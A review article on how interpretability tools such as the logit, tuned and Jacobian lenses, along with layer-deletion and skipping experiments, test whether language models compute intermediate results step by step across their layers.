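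Gurnee and colleagues found this behaviour in a real model. On a question whose unstated intermediate result was Mars and whose answer was "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red", but only fragments of words below layer 58. "Mars" sometimes appeared further down the tuned lens's ranking, crowded out by likely outputs. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate results, the tuned lens recovered fewer of them than the logit lens did, although it was better at predicting the model's output at every layer. (Both did worse than the Jacobian lens, which the same researchers designed to find such results.)

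*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, explains why. A map fitted to the final layer estimates what the model will probably represent at the end, given what it represents now. The best estimate includes concepts that later layers have yet to compute. The tuned lens's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, is consistent with this. It says the lens gives "the best prediction that can be made" from a layer, which needn't be a prediction the model has already made.

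The logit lens tends to make the opposite error and miss answers that are present. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model put it into words. The researchers checked whether each method found the correct answer in the activations at 8,864 reasoning steps. At middle layers the two methods agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and in nearly all the other cases only Patchscopes found the answer. Patchscopes can make mistakes too, but the comparison suggests that the logit lens misses many answers and seldom shows one that isn't there. The model may therefore have found "France" even when the logit lens doesn't show it.

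Both lenses are also limited to ranking single tokens, and more training can't change this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this as a limitation of the whole family of methods. A word that the tokenizer splits into pieces can appear only as fragments, and a relation such as "this person is lying to that one" has no token. Since the lenses translate everything into possible outputs, it is unsurprising that the middle layers look like drafts of the output.

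### Testing whether the model uses what the lens reads

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens picks up correlations the model doesn't use. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's prediction. They then set the model's activations along each direction to their average value and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

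A second test, on Pythia 160M, measured whether the same intervention changed the lens's prediction and the model's output in similar ways. The researchers replaced the activations along the lens's ten most important directions with values from another text. The two changes tended to be similar, especially at later layers, and were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

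These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't simply exploit features that the model doesn't use, at least in these two small models. But a lens that predicts the answer before the model has computed it would pass them too. In the Eiffel Tower example, erasing the tower at layer 10 lowers the lens's probability for "euro" from 79 to 49 per cent. It also prevents the model from getting to France, and then to the euro. The lens and the model respond in the same direction, even though the model hasn't taken either step by layer 10. The tests show that the lens reads information the answer depends on, but that information could be an input to later steps rather than a provisional answer.

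Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of readouts to detect attacks hidden in prompts. This can work whether or not the lens reaches a prediction before the model does. That timing matters much more for a monitor that treats the readouts as a record of reasoning.

Gupta and colleagues avoided the lens altogether in one experiment. They took the activation at the answer position while Pythia 6.9B was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The later layers no longer replaced the wrong kind of answer with the right one, which suggests that collecting the options and choosing between them are different jobs. (A gradual process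 with too few layers left to recover could look similar.)

In three of the four models, the tuned lens put the change from collecting the options to choosing among them at about the same depth as this experiment did. In Llama 3 8B it put the change too late. The researchers counted the options as collected only when they filled the top places in the readout, and in that model other tokens, such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter, still took up some of those places after the model had started choosing.

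## Removing layers and measuring what the later ones do

Lenses show what someone could predict from a layer, but not what would happen without that layer. To find that out, researchers delete layers, change their order or skip them for part of a text, then measure what changes in the layers above and in the output.

### Deleting and swapping neighbours

Language models keep working when a layer is removed, much as the image networks of Veit and colleagues did. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed each layer in turn, or swapped it with an adjacent one, and ran the altered model on a million tokens of varied text without retraining it. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original's prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the first or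 last layers. Models with more layers held up better.

Removing or moving the first layer severely damaged predictions in every model, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues think this layer extends the embedding, so without it all the other layers receive unfamiliar input. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but much less in GPT-2. In the middle of the stack, swaps did less harm than deletions, so running both layers seems to matter more there than their order.

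From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into whole words and names | Attention goes mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out what the words mean in context | Probes improve quickly, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
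| Prediction ensembling | Turn these meanings into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from about the middle |
| Residual sharpening | Clear away leftovers and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The third stage is named for the idea that many neurons each contribute to predicting the next token. In one test, probes on several such neurons together predicted whether a word would end in "-ing" better than probes on any one of them. If the scheme is right, the distinct-computation view fits the first half of the layers better, and the refinement view fits the second half better. But Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and averaging over so many tokens could hide what happens on a particular kind of input.

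### When two layers can trade places

Two layers can do different jobs even if swapping their order does no harm. Suppose one layer retrieves a country's capital and the next retrieves its currency. Both use the country's identity, but neither uses the other's result, so they could run in either order. Replacing the currency layer with a second copy of the capital layer, however, would leave the model unable to name the currency.

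In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) turns this distinction into two tests. In a replacement, one layer's weights overwrite another's, so the first layer runs twice and the second is gone. In an interchange, the two layers trade places and each still runs once. A pair passes if the model's predictions change by an average KL divergence of less than 0.10 nats (about 0.14 bits). Garcia also used each test's scores to choose three layers to remove, and measured how much the perplexity rose.

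| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that pass replacement | 0 of 102 | 27 of 31 |
| Pairs that pass interchange | 18 of 102 | 31 of 31 |
| Rise in perplexity, layers chosen by replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| Rise in perplexity, layers chosen by interchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |

The Qwen pairs were up to three layers apart and the Llama pairs were all neighbours, so the counts aren't directly comparable. In Qwen3-8B, no layer could replace a nearby one, although some of the same layers could swap places. In Llama, most neighbouring pairs passed both tests. Whether layers are "interchangeable" therefore depends on the model and on whether the word means that one layer can replace another or that two can swap places.

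Training widens the gap between the tests. Before training, replacing a layer in Pythia 1.4B changed the predictions by 0.034 more than interchanging layers did. By the end of training, the difference was 0.403. Layers that repeated one operation would pass both tests, so the widening gap counts against the idea that a model keeps repeating the same step.

Garcia also argues that two layers that can trade places must contribute almost independently. That doesn't follow. Let gᵢ(x) be what layer i adds to a residual stream x. Running layer i before layer j adds

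gᵢ(x) + gⱼ(x + gᵢ(x))

and running j first adds

gⱼ(x) + gᵢ(x + gⱼ(x))

The two sums are equal whenever layer i changes layer j's addition by exactly as much as j changes i's, even if the changes aren't zero. In the toy network C, where every layer closes half the remaining gap, swapping any two layers leaves the output unchanged, even though each layer halves what the next one adds.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the change directly. For neighbouring layers i and j, they calculated

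gⱼ(x + gᵢ(x)) − gⱼ(x)

which is zero if layer j ignores what layer i wrote. In Pythia 6.9B, its size was 30 per cent of the size of layer j's whole addition before training and 54 per cent after 64,000 training steps. They also isolated what groups of up to six consecutive layers produce only when all of them are present. Subtracting this part from the residual stream raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length, in all seven models and for every group size.

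So neighbouring layers in trained models don't contribute independently, but they may not be building on each other's results. The measure also counts a layer that cancels its neighbour's output, and Patrawala and colleagues found a lot of cancelling.

The same models look much more like ensembles when measured another way. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) that most middle layers of Pythia 410M turn the residual stream by a similar small angle for 99.6 per cent of tokens, and that each turn is smaller in deeper Pythia models. In a formula they fitted to about 200 results from models of different shapes, the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They attribute this to similar layers averaging out one another's errors.

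Kim and Lim also tested Pythia 410M, and the interaction between neighbouring layers grew during training there too. The two findings are compatible, because the angle by which a layer turns the vector doesn't show what the layer wrote. In network B, the layer that writes "spider" could turn the vector as little as any other layer. Average loss is also calculated mostly over routine tokens, for which a model may not need many steps.

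### What a deletion test can miss

Developers remove layers, or "prune" them, to make models cheaper to run. Pruned models often do well on multiple-choice tests, where researchers only compare the probabilities a model gives to each option. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same exam questions in two ways. When they compared probabilities, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When they had the models write out an answer, removing middle and later layers also lowered scores substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, removing any one of certain layers lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

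Errors can accumulate when a model writes out a solution. If a model with layers removed picks the same token as the original 95 per cent of the time, it will depart from the original about five times in a 100-token solution, and one wrong digit can spoil the answer. But accumulation is only part of the explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still lowered accuracy substantially, but removing a layer left the ability to summarise text mostly intact.

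Shrestha and colleagues also tried to repair pruned models by training them on the intact model's answers. Llama recovered about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. On GSM8K it reached only 51.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.3 per cent before pruning, even after training on the same kind of problem. They used little compute, but another team's model, trained on about 94 billion tokens after losing half its layers, also kept only about half of the original's score.

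Robustness to deletion rules out the possibility that every prediction depends on a single sequence of steps through all the layers, but it doesn't rule out steps altogether. A layer that connects landmarks with countries might be essential to the Eiffel Tower question and useless for nearly every other token in a million, so the model's average performance over those tokens wouldn't reveal the layer's importance.

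Two layers may also be able to compensate for each other, so that deleting only one does little harm. Garcia removed three layers of GPT-2 Medium one at a time, which raised perplexity by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 per cent. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3 per cent, more than the 17 per cent sum of the separate increases.

A collapse in accuracy after a layer is deleted also doesn't prove that the layer had computed a step. The deletion gives the later layers an input unlike anything they received in training, and they may fail for that reason alone.

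### The change near the middle

Measuring only the output doesn't show whether a layer contributed to the prediction itself or produced something that other layers needed. Csordás and colleagues therefore recorded how each later layer responded when they skipped an earlier one. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on just ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems. They repeated the main tests on smaller and larger Llama models and on three Qwen 3 models.

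They first compared the length of each layer's addition to the residual stream with the length of the stream itself. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The stream grows longer as layers add to it, which makes later additions relatively smaller, but this alone would more likely cause a gradual decline than a sudden one.

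The direction of the additions changed at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues calculated the cosine between what a layer adds and what is already there. A positive value means the layer strengthens existing content, a negative value means it erases some, and a value near zero means it writes in a new direction. The cosine was briefly positive in the early layers, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and turned positive near the middle.

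The researchers point out that this measure can't show everything a layer does. Suppose a layer removes one unit of existing content and writes three units in a new direction. Its cosine is about −0.32, which looks like erasing, even though the layer mostly wrote new content.

The skipping experiment is stronger evidence, because it is a causal intervention. For each skipped layer, Csordás and colleagues calculated how much every later layer's addition changed:

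change = ‖normal addition − addition after the skip‖ / ‖normal addition‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The researchers kept the largest value across all tokens and prompts, so that a dependence would count even if it appeared only once. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less, but affected the model's output about as much as skipping one in the first half. The late layers therefore matter to the prediction without depending much on one another, more like the layers of network A than those of network B.

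A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a late layer hardly affected those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, which suggests that most late layers don't produce results for later tokens to use. Logit lens readouts also began to approach the final output quickly at about the depth where these effects faded.

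The architecture accounts for some of this difference between the halves. In an 80-layer model, the output of layer 60 can affect later tokens only through layers 61 to 80, while the output of layer 10 can be used by 70 more layers. But this advantage shrinks a little with every layer, so it doesn't explain a sharp change near the middle.

The overall pattern is compatible with mechanisms that span several layers. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's addition from another layer's input, they found strong connections between a few pairs of layers, some of them far apart. They compare these connections to induction heads, a mechanism in which attention heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated phrase.

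The boundary can also be above the halfway point. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to collect information without building on each other's results from earlier tokens, and a layer around the 40th of 64 combined most of it. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) located the point where the cosine changes sign in twelve models of the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all but one, this point was between 56 and 75 per cent of the way up.

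A similar pattern appears in models that never read ordinary text. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the skipping test on 26 protein models, some of which don't process their input from left to right. In most of them, skipping many of the late layers had little effect on later computation at other positions. In one family, ESM3, skipping the earliest layers had the least effect. The usual pattern probably has more to do with how deep transformers train than with language, but it isn't inevitable.

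### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues tested their prediction that harder problems should use more layers with a depth score:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where l is a layer's number and eₗ is the effect that skipping it has on later tokens. With effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a four-layer model, the score would be 2. If the effects were 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, it would be 3, because the later layers would matter more.

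They calculated the score for MATH, a collection of difficult maths problems sorted by level, and MQuAKE, a set of questions with a known number of hops. They used 20 random examples for each level or number of hops, and the score didn't rise with difficulty in either set. The Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

They also tested single questions by replacing the residual stream at one token, after one layer, with an uninformative average and checking whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every part of the question mattered until about the middle of the network, and then all the parts stopped mattering at about the same depth. If the model had worked through the problem one operation per layer, the numbers for the last operation should have mattered for longer than the earlier ones. The results for a two-hop question were less clear.

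In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models do anything that shallower ones can't. They trained a separate linear map from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway through each model. The researchers concluded that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

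This is weaker evidence than the skipping tests. It comes from a single pair of models. Both start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same text, so we should expect some match in relative depth. The average error of a map could also hide a small but important result that only the larger model computes.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), a study of underused layers, tested each layer by replacing it with its best-fitting linear map. By this test, all the layers of a 12-layer model were useful. A deeper model had 18 useful layers and 14 that a linear map could replace with little loss in performance.

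However, Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 open models, deeper ones performed better on standard tests, even after controlling for width. Extra layers can improve a model's predictions without giving it longer chains of reasoning.

Hu and colleagues found little difference in how many layers models used for everyday reasoning, school maths and competition maths. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more of their layers than the models they came from, so their better results probably come from the written steps. The researchers acknowledge that some of the measurements were unstable. By one measure, for example, a small model's "effective depth" was layer 20 on everyday reasoning, layer 24 on competition maths and layer 1 on school maths.

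### Chains of family relations

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect using a task with a controllable number of steps. The models read short stories about families. A story might say that Anna has a son called Ben and that Ben has a sister called Clara, then end with "Therefore, Clara is Anna's", which the model has to complete with "daughter". The stories contained chains of 2 to 10 relations, with 100 test stories for each length, and every answer was a single token. The models ranged from 117 million to 14 billion parameters.

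With the logit lens, answers began to appear at the same layer in most of the smaller models, whatever the length of the chain, and they were often wrong. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the right answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

To follow the information itself, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original activation at a single layer and position. They measured how far this brought back the original answer:

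recovery = (d_restored − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed)

where d is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. Restoring the activation at the changed word helps only until other positions have collected the information. Restoring it at the last position helps only once the information has arrived there.

Each setting had up to 30 stories. With longer chains, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the last position earlier, though not in a set of more varied stories. The models therefore used more layers to combine information when the chain was longer, by starting sooner. This is some evidence that they adapt to the length of the chain, but not that they add one layer of work for each extra relation.

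The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. In the models where they trained all the weights, the right answers to longer chains appeared in later layers, and the models used many more layers to combine information. These models also lost their general ability to write and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that they had no spare layers for longer chains.

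Only limited changes could be made to the attention parts of other models. These models kept their general abilities and handled the longer chains, but reached answers to easy and hard stories at about the same depth. They still used more layers to combine information from longer stories.

Csordás and colleagues saw something similar in arithmetic. Small models they trained from scratch used more layers for later steps, whereas fine-tuning an existing Llama model had only a marginal effect. Transformers can evidently learn to use more depth on longer problems, but training on general text doesn't strongly encourage this.

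### Why the two sets of results differ

Curth and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how the earlier studies defined difficulty and averaged their results. A MATH level measures how hard a problem is for people, not how many steps a model has to take before writing any one token, and the long written solution to a hard problem may consist mostly of easy tokens. In the family stories, by contrast, the length of the chain is known exactly and the story supplies every fact.

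Hu and colleagues averaged depth over the tokens in each answer, which can hide a rare effect. If one token in a 50-token answer takes 20 extra layers, the average depth rises by only 0.4 of a layer. When the answer is a single token, all the work that produces it has to happen before that token, so there are no other tokens to dilute the effect.

The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens. Suppose a model identifies France at layer 20 and the euro at layer 60, both at the last position before the answer. Layer 60 would be essential, but it would add little to the score because its output helps determine the token the model is about to write. The experiment that erased single tokens has a similar limitation. It shows when the model last needs to read a number from its original position, but not when it finishes working with a copy elsewhere.

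Neither objection accounts for the finding that late layers depend little on one another, because that test included the current token. The results of Curth and colleagues have an alternative explanation, which is that a right answer could appear later because the evidence for it is weaker. For example, an answer's lead reaches 2 after four layers if each layer adds 0.5, but after eight if each adds 0.25, even though no layer uses another's result in either case. The same alternative explanation applies to the finding of Gupta and colleagues that models settle easier predictions at earlier layers.

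General-purpose models most likely adapt their depth to the problem a little, but measurements averaged over long answers are too coarse to detect it. A model may therefore still take successive steps on a particular question even if the average depth doesn't rise with difficulty. However, such a flat average makes it unlikely that models routinely use many more layers on harder problems.

The evidence about how the earlier and later layers differ is firmer. In most of the models tested, the late layers mainly adjust the prediction for the current token, while the first half does work that later layers and later tokens depend on. Intermediate results that a model will use again are therefore likely to be found before the point where this changes, which may be halfway through the layers or nearer two-thirds. The late layers are still worth watching because they can change the answer. On the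 longest family stories, the logit lens showed Phi-4-Reasoning with the right answer in up to 50 per cent of cases at middle layers, but only 10 per cent were still right by the last layer. The model's top choice there was often a blank line to fill in.

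## Intermediate results that appear in order

Removing a layer disrupts everything that layer does. Changing a single unstated fact inside the model, such as replacing France with Japan, is a more precise causal test. If the model works in distinct steps, the replacement should change the answer only when it is made at or before a certain layer, because after that layer the model has already used the original fact.

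### Two-hop questions before 2026

In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for both steps in Llama 2 models, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which doesn't name the singer, Stevie Wonder. They found strong evidence that the models identified the singer, but only moderate evidence that the models then used his identity to find his mother. Larger models showed clearer signs of the first step but not of the second.

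Biran and colleagues, also in 2024, found that timing explains some of the failures. In the open models they tested, the unstated fact tended to appear in early layers, and the second lookup happened later. If the first step finished too late, the layers that held the second fact had already run. To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model extra layers. For up to 66 per cent of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy led to the right answer. This count is generous, and extra layers could also help a model that was only refining a guess.

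*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, traced both steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. But the model was also using a learned shortcut at the same time, which went directly from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

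### How the Jacobian lens works

The 2025 method requires researchers to train a large second network for each model they study. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that takes less compute, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures what the model would be more likely to write if the residual stream changed slightly at a given layer.

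For each passage of text, the researchers calculate how quickly every number in the final residual stream changes as each number at the earlier layer changes. These rates form a matrix called the Jacobian. If the residual stream has 5,000 numbers, the matrix has 25 million entries. A change at one token can affect the output there and at every later token, so each pair of positions has its own matrix. The researchers average all of these over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, which leaves one matrix per layer:

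J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last operations:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l)h))

The matrix takes the place of the remaining layers. The result is a ranking of words that the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

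The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) leaves the activation unchanged. The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but that matrix is trained to predict the output. The Jacobian lens isn't trained to predict anything, and at most layers it predicts the next token worse than either of the other lenses. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable.

The averaging matters because the same concept has different effects in different contexts. Suppose researchers push the activations slightly towards "spider" in four passages, with these invented effects on the scores of three words:

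| Passage | "spider" | "8" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting an animal's legs | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| What webs consist of | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Common fears | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Animals in the garden | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average ranks "spider" first because the push makes that word more likely in every passage, whereas the first passage alone would suggest that this direction means "8". The lens therefore tends to show the concept itself rather than how the model is about to use it.

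The lens doesn't need much data. With as few as ten passages, it recovered known intermediate results better than the logit and tuned lenses did. But its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show little except the next token. (Anthropic's paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 whatever a model's real depth, so layer 71 is 71 per cent of the way up.)

### Exchanging a spider for an ant

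When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

The lens also gives a direction in the residual stream for each word in the vocabulary, and researchers can use these directions to change an activation. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation alone. In symbols,

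h_new = h + V(c_exchanged − c)

where the columns of V are the two directions and c holds the two amounts. If an activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it would contain 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the exchange. The researchers did this at every token position and let the forward pass continue. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

If the model had got "8" directly from the words "legs" and "webs", exchanging "spider" should not have changed its answer to "6", unless the directions for "spider" and "8" overlap. In that case, the exchange would have swapped a little of "8" for "6" without any second step. To test this, the researchers also exchanged the answers themselves. If the spider exchange worked only because of the overlap, both exchanges should take effect at the same depth. Among the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate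 result took effect about 17 per cent earlier than exchanging the answer, so the model was using "spider" before it had computed "8".

The full test had 50 two-hop prompts, each with a replacement chosen at random from the same category as the original. Swapping in the replacement made the matching answer the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is a demanding standard because damage to the activation could easily make a model stop answering "8" but would rarely make it give the one answer that fits the replacement.

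The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have taken a shortcut on those questions, like the one from Dallas to Austin, or the lens's direction may only roughly match the one the model uses, so that much of the original concept remained after the exchange. The researchers expect that concepts without a single-token name account for some of the failures.

### Three numbers in sequence

Two-hop questions have only one unstated result, so they can't show a longer series of steps. To look for one, the researchers gave Opus 4.5 the problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has the intermediate results 21 and 42. The model correctly answered 49.

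None of the three numbers appeared in the readout during the first third of the layers. They then rose through the ranking together until about layer 71, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

The readouts showed different numbers, in the order in which a person would calculate them. If the layers had been refining one estimate, we would expect early readouts to show rough versions of 49, perhaps "50" or "forty". But the order is less clear than this suggests. The three numbers also rose together, which may only mean that the model was predicting some number. And the researchers sampled just 25 layers, so a gap of eight layers on their scale is only two measurements.

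More convincingly, they confirmed the order without using the lens. They averaged the model's activations over many problems in which the first sum was 21, and over many others in which it was not. They then added the difference between the averages to the residual stream at a single layer while the model worked on the original problem. They did the same for 42 and 49.

| Value | Where it reaches the top of the readout | Where replacing it changes the answer |
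|---|---|---|
| 21 | Around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | Around layer 79 | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | Final layers | Last few layers |

Replacing 21 in layers well above 71 had no effect, as we would expect if the model had already used the number by then. If the model were gradually improving an estimate of 49, we would not expect it to stop depending on 21 just where it starts depending on 42.

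Another experiment, on Sonnet 4.5, shows that later layers apply different operations to different intermediate results. When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, the model's top answer became 133 (63 × 2 + 7). When they replaced 42 with 63, it became 70 (63 + 7). The same number led to different answers because the part of the calculation still to come depended on which result it replaced. This is difficult to explain without distinct steps.

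### Parallel routes within a step

The readouts show results but not how the model gets from one to the next. Some of the working also doesn't look like a line of arithmetic. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "doubled" before 42 appeared, so the model had apparently merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

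The first addition, of 4 and 17, left hardly any trace. The lens showed 21 already computed, and replacing the 4 or the 17 with other numbers had almost no effect on the answer. The model must have added them in some form that the lens doesn't pick up.

The 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests what that form might be. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one route and worked out its last digit along another, then combined the two to get 95. Neither route depended on the other's result, so they ran in parallel.

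Gurnee and colleagues later used the Jacobian lens to examine a component that earlier work on arithmetic had found to be active when a sum ends in 95. The component responds to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are near 95, and it combines this partial information into an exact result by promoting numbers that meet both conditions.

A step such as 4 + 17 may thus consist of several computations done in parallel. The steps still have an order, because the model needs 21 before it can get to 42, but each step can contain estimates that the model combines and corrects. The refinement view could be right about how a model reaches 21 even though the distinct-computation view is right about what the model then does with it.

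### Simpler explanations and an outside replication

The outside review that Anthropic requested looked for simpler explanations of the two-hop results. For example, given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might associate champagne with Frenchness in general, separately work out that the answer should be a capital, and add the two to get Paris without first identifying France.

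If exchanging France and exchanging Paris both worked by changing the Frenchness, they should be about equally effective in the same layers. In Claude's middle layers, exchanging the intermediate result worked much better than exchanging the answer, so the reviewer thought this explanation unlikely. But the reviewer's team also reproduced the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. There the two exchanges were comparably effective on some prompts, and the Frenchness explanation may well be right for those.

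That explanation is much less convincing for an example that doesn't involve facts. The researchers showed Claude a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. Claude had to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, then reply with one letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these contents between the two versions, the model's choice reversed in both. The reviewer found no good alternative to the obvious reading, that the model settled on a strategy at the full stop and turned it into a letter afterwards.

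In the work on Qwen, the lens also showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" after a line that could be prose or verse, followed shortly by "song" or "poem". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text. These results are preliminary, and such interventions can impair a model generally. If they hold up, intermediate results include operations the model is carrying out, like "doubled" in the arithmetic problem, as well as facts it has found.

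### Other models, other results

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted their own lens to the same Qwen model. They used the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", in which the unstated fact is Italy. Their averaged matrix carried "Italy" across 39 of the model's 64 layers but was otherwise a poor substitute for those layers. The vector it produced had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the real one, and over the same distance its top word matched the model's final choice only 2 per cent of the time.

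Wang and Reid also found that a lens can miss meaningful content that is present in the model. The model Ouro runs the same 48 layers four times in each forward pass. A lens fitted to the end of the last run showed only punctuation for the first three runs. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each run, meaningful content appeared from the second run onwards.

The spider example partly works on a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), a walkthrough of the method, applies the lens to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. With the logit lens, "eight" appeared at layer 29. The words appeared in the right order, but the walkthrough includes no exchange on this model, so we don't know whether the model used "spiders" to get to "eight".

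One attempt at replication failed. An independent researcher compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked GPT-2's own choice of next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This alone isn't surprising, since the lens also predicts the next token badly in Claude. But it also did worse on the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to dismiss because the lens averages over effects on later tokens. Fitting it to 150 passages instead of 30 made no real difference.

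The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so it is hard to show an improvement over it on that model. The test also included no questions with intermediate results. It is therefore a reason to doubt that the lens being tested is useful on small, old models, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether models reason in steps.

### What an average can hide

The most serious mathematical objection is that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. If a push in some direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero, and the lens misses a direction that matters in every context. In four open language models, the average Jacobian looked quite different from the individual ones,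 judging by how strongly each stretches the vectors it multiplies.

They then worked out what the lens favours. Its response to a direction v is the product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the direction's effect on the output, ρ_τ(v) measures how steady that effect is across later tokens, and ρ_c(v) measures how similar it is across contexts. Both ρ values run from 0 to 1. A direction with an effect of 4 and ρ values of 0.5 gets a response of 1, the same as a direction with an effect of 1 that is perfectly steady and consistent. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on tiny transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they could vary each factor separately. The lens mostly ranked directions in the order the theory predicted.

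This helps explain how the lens works more than it counts against it. The lens should find concepts such as "spider", which many parts of a model can use in many contexts. But it could easily miss a result that only one narrow mechanism uses, or whose effect depends on the context. A sequence of readouts may therefore leave out steps, as it seems to have done with the addition of 4 and 17.

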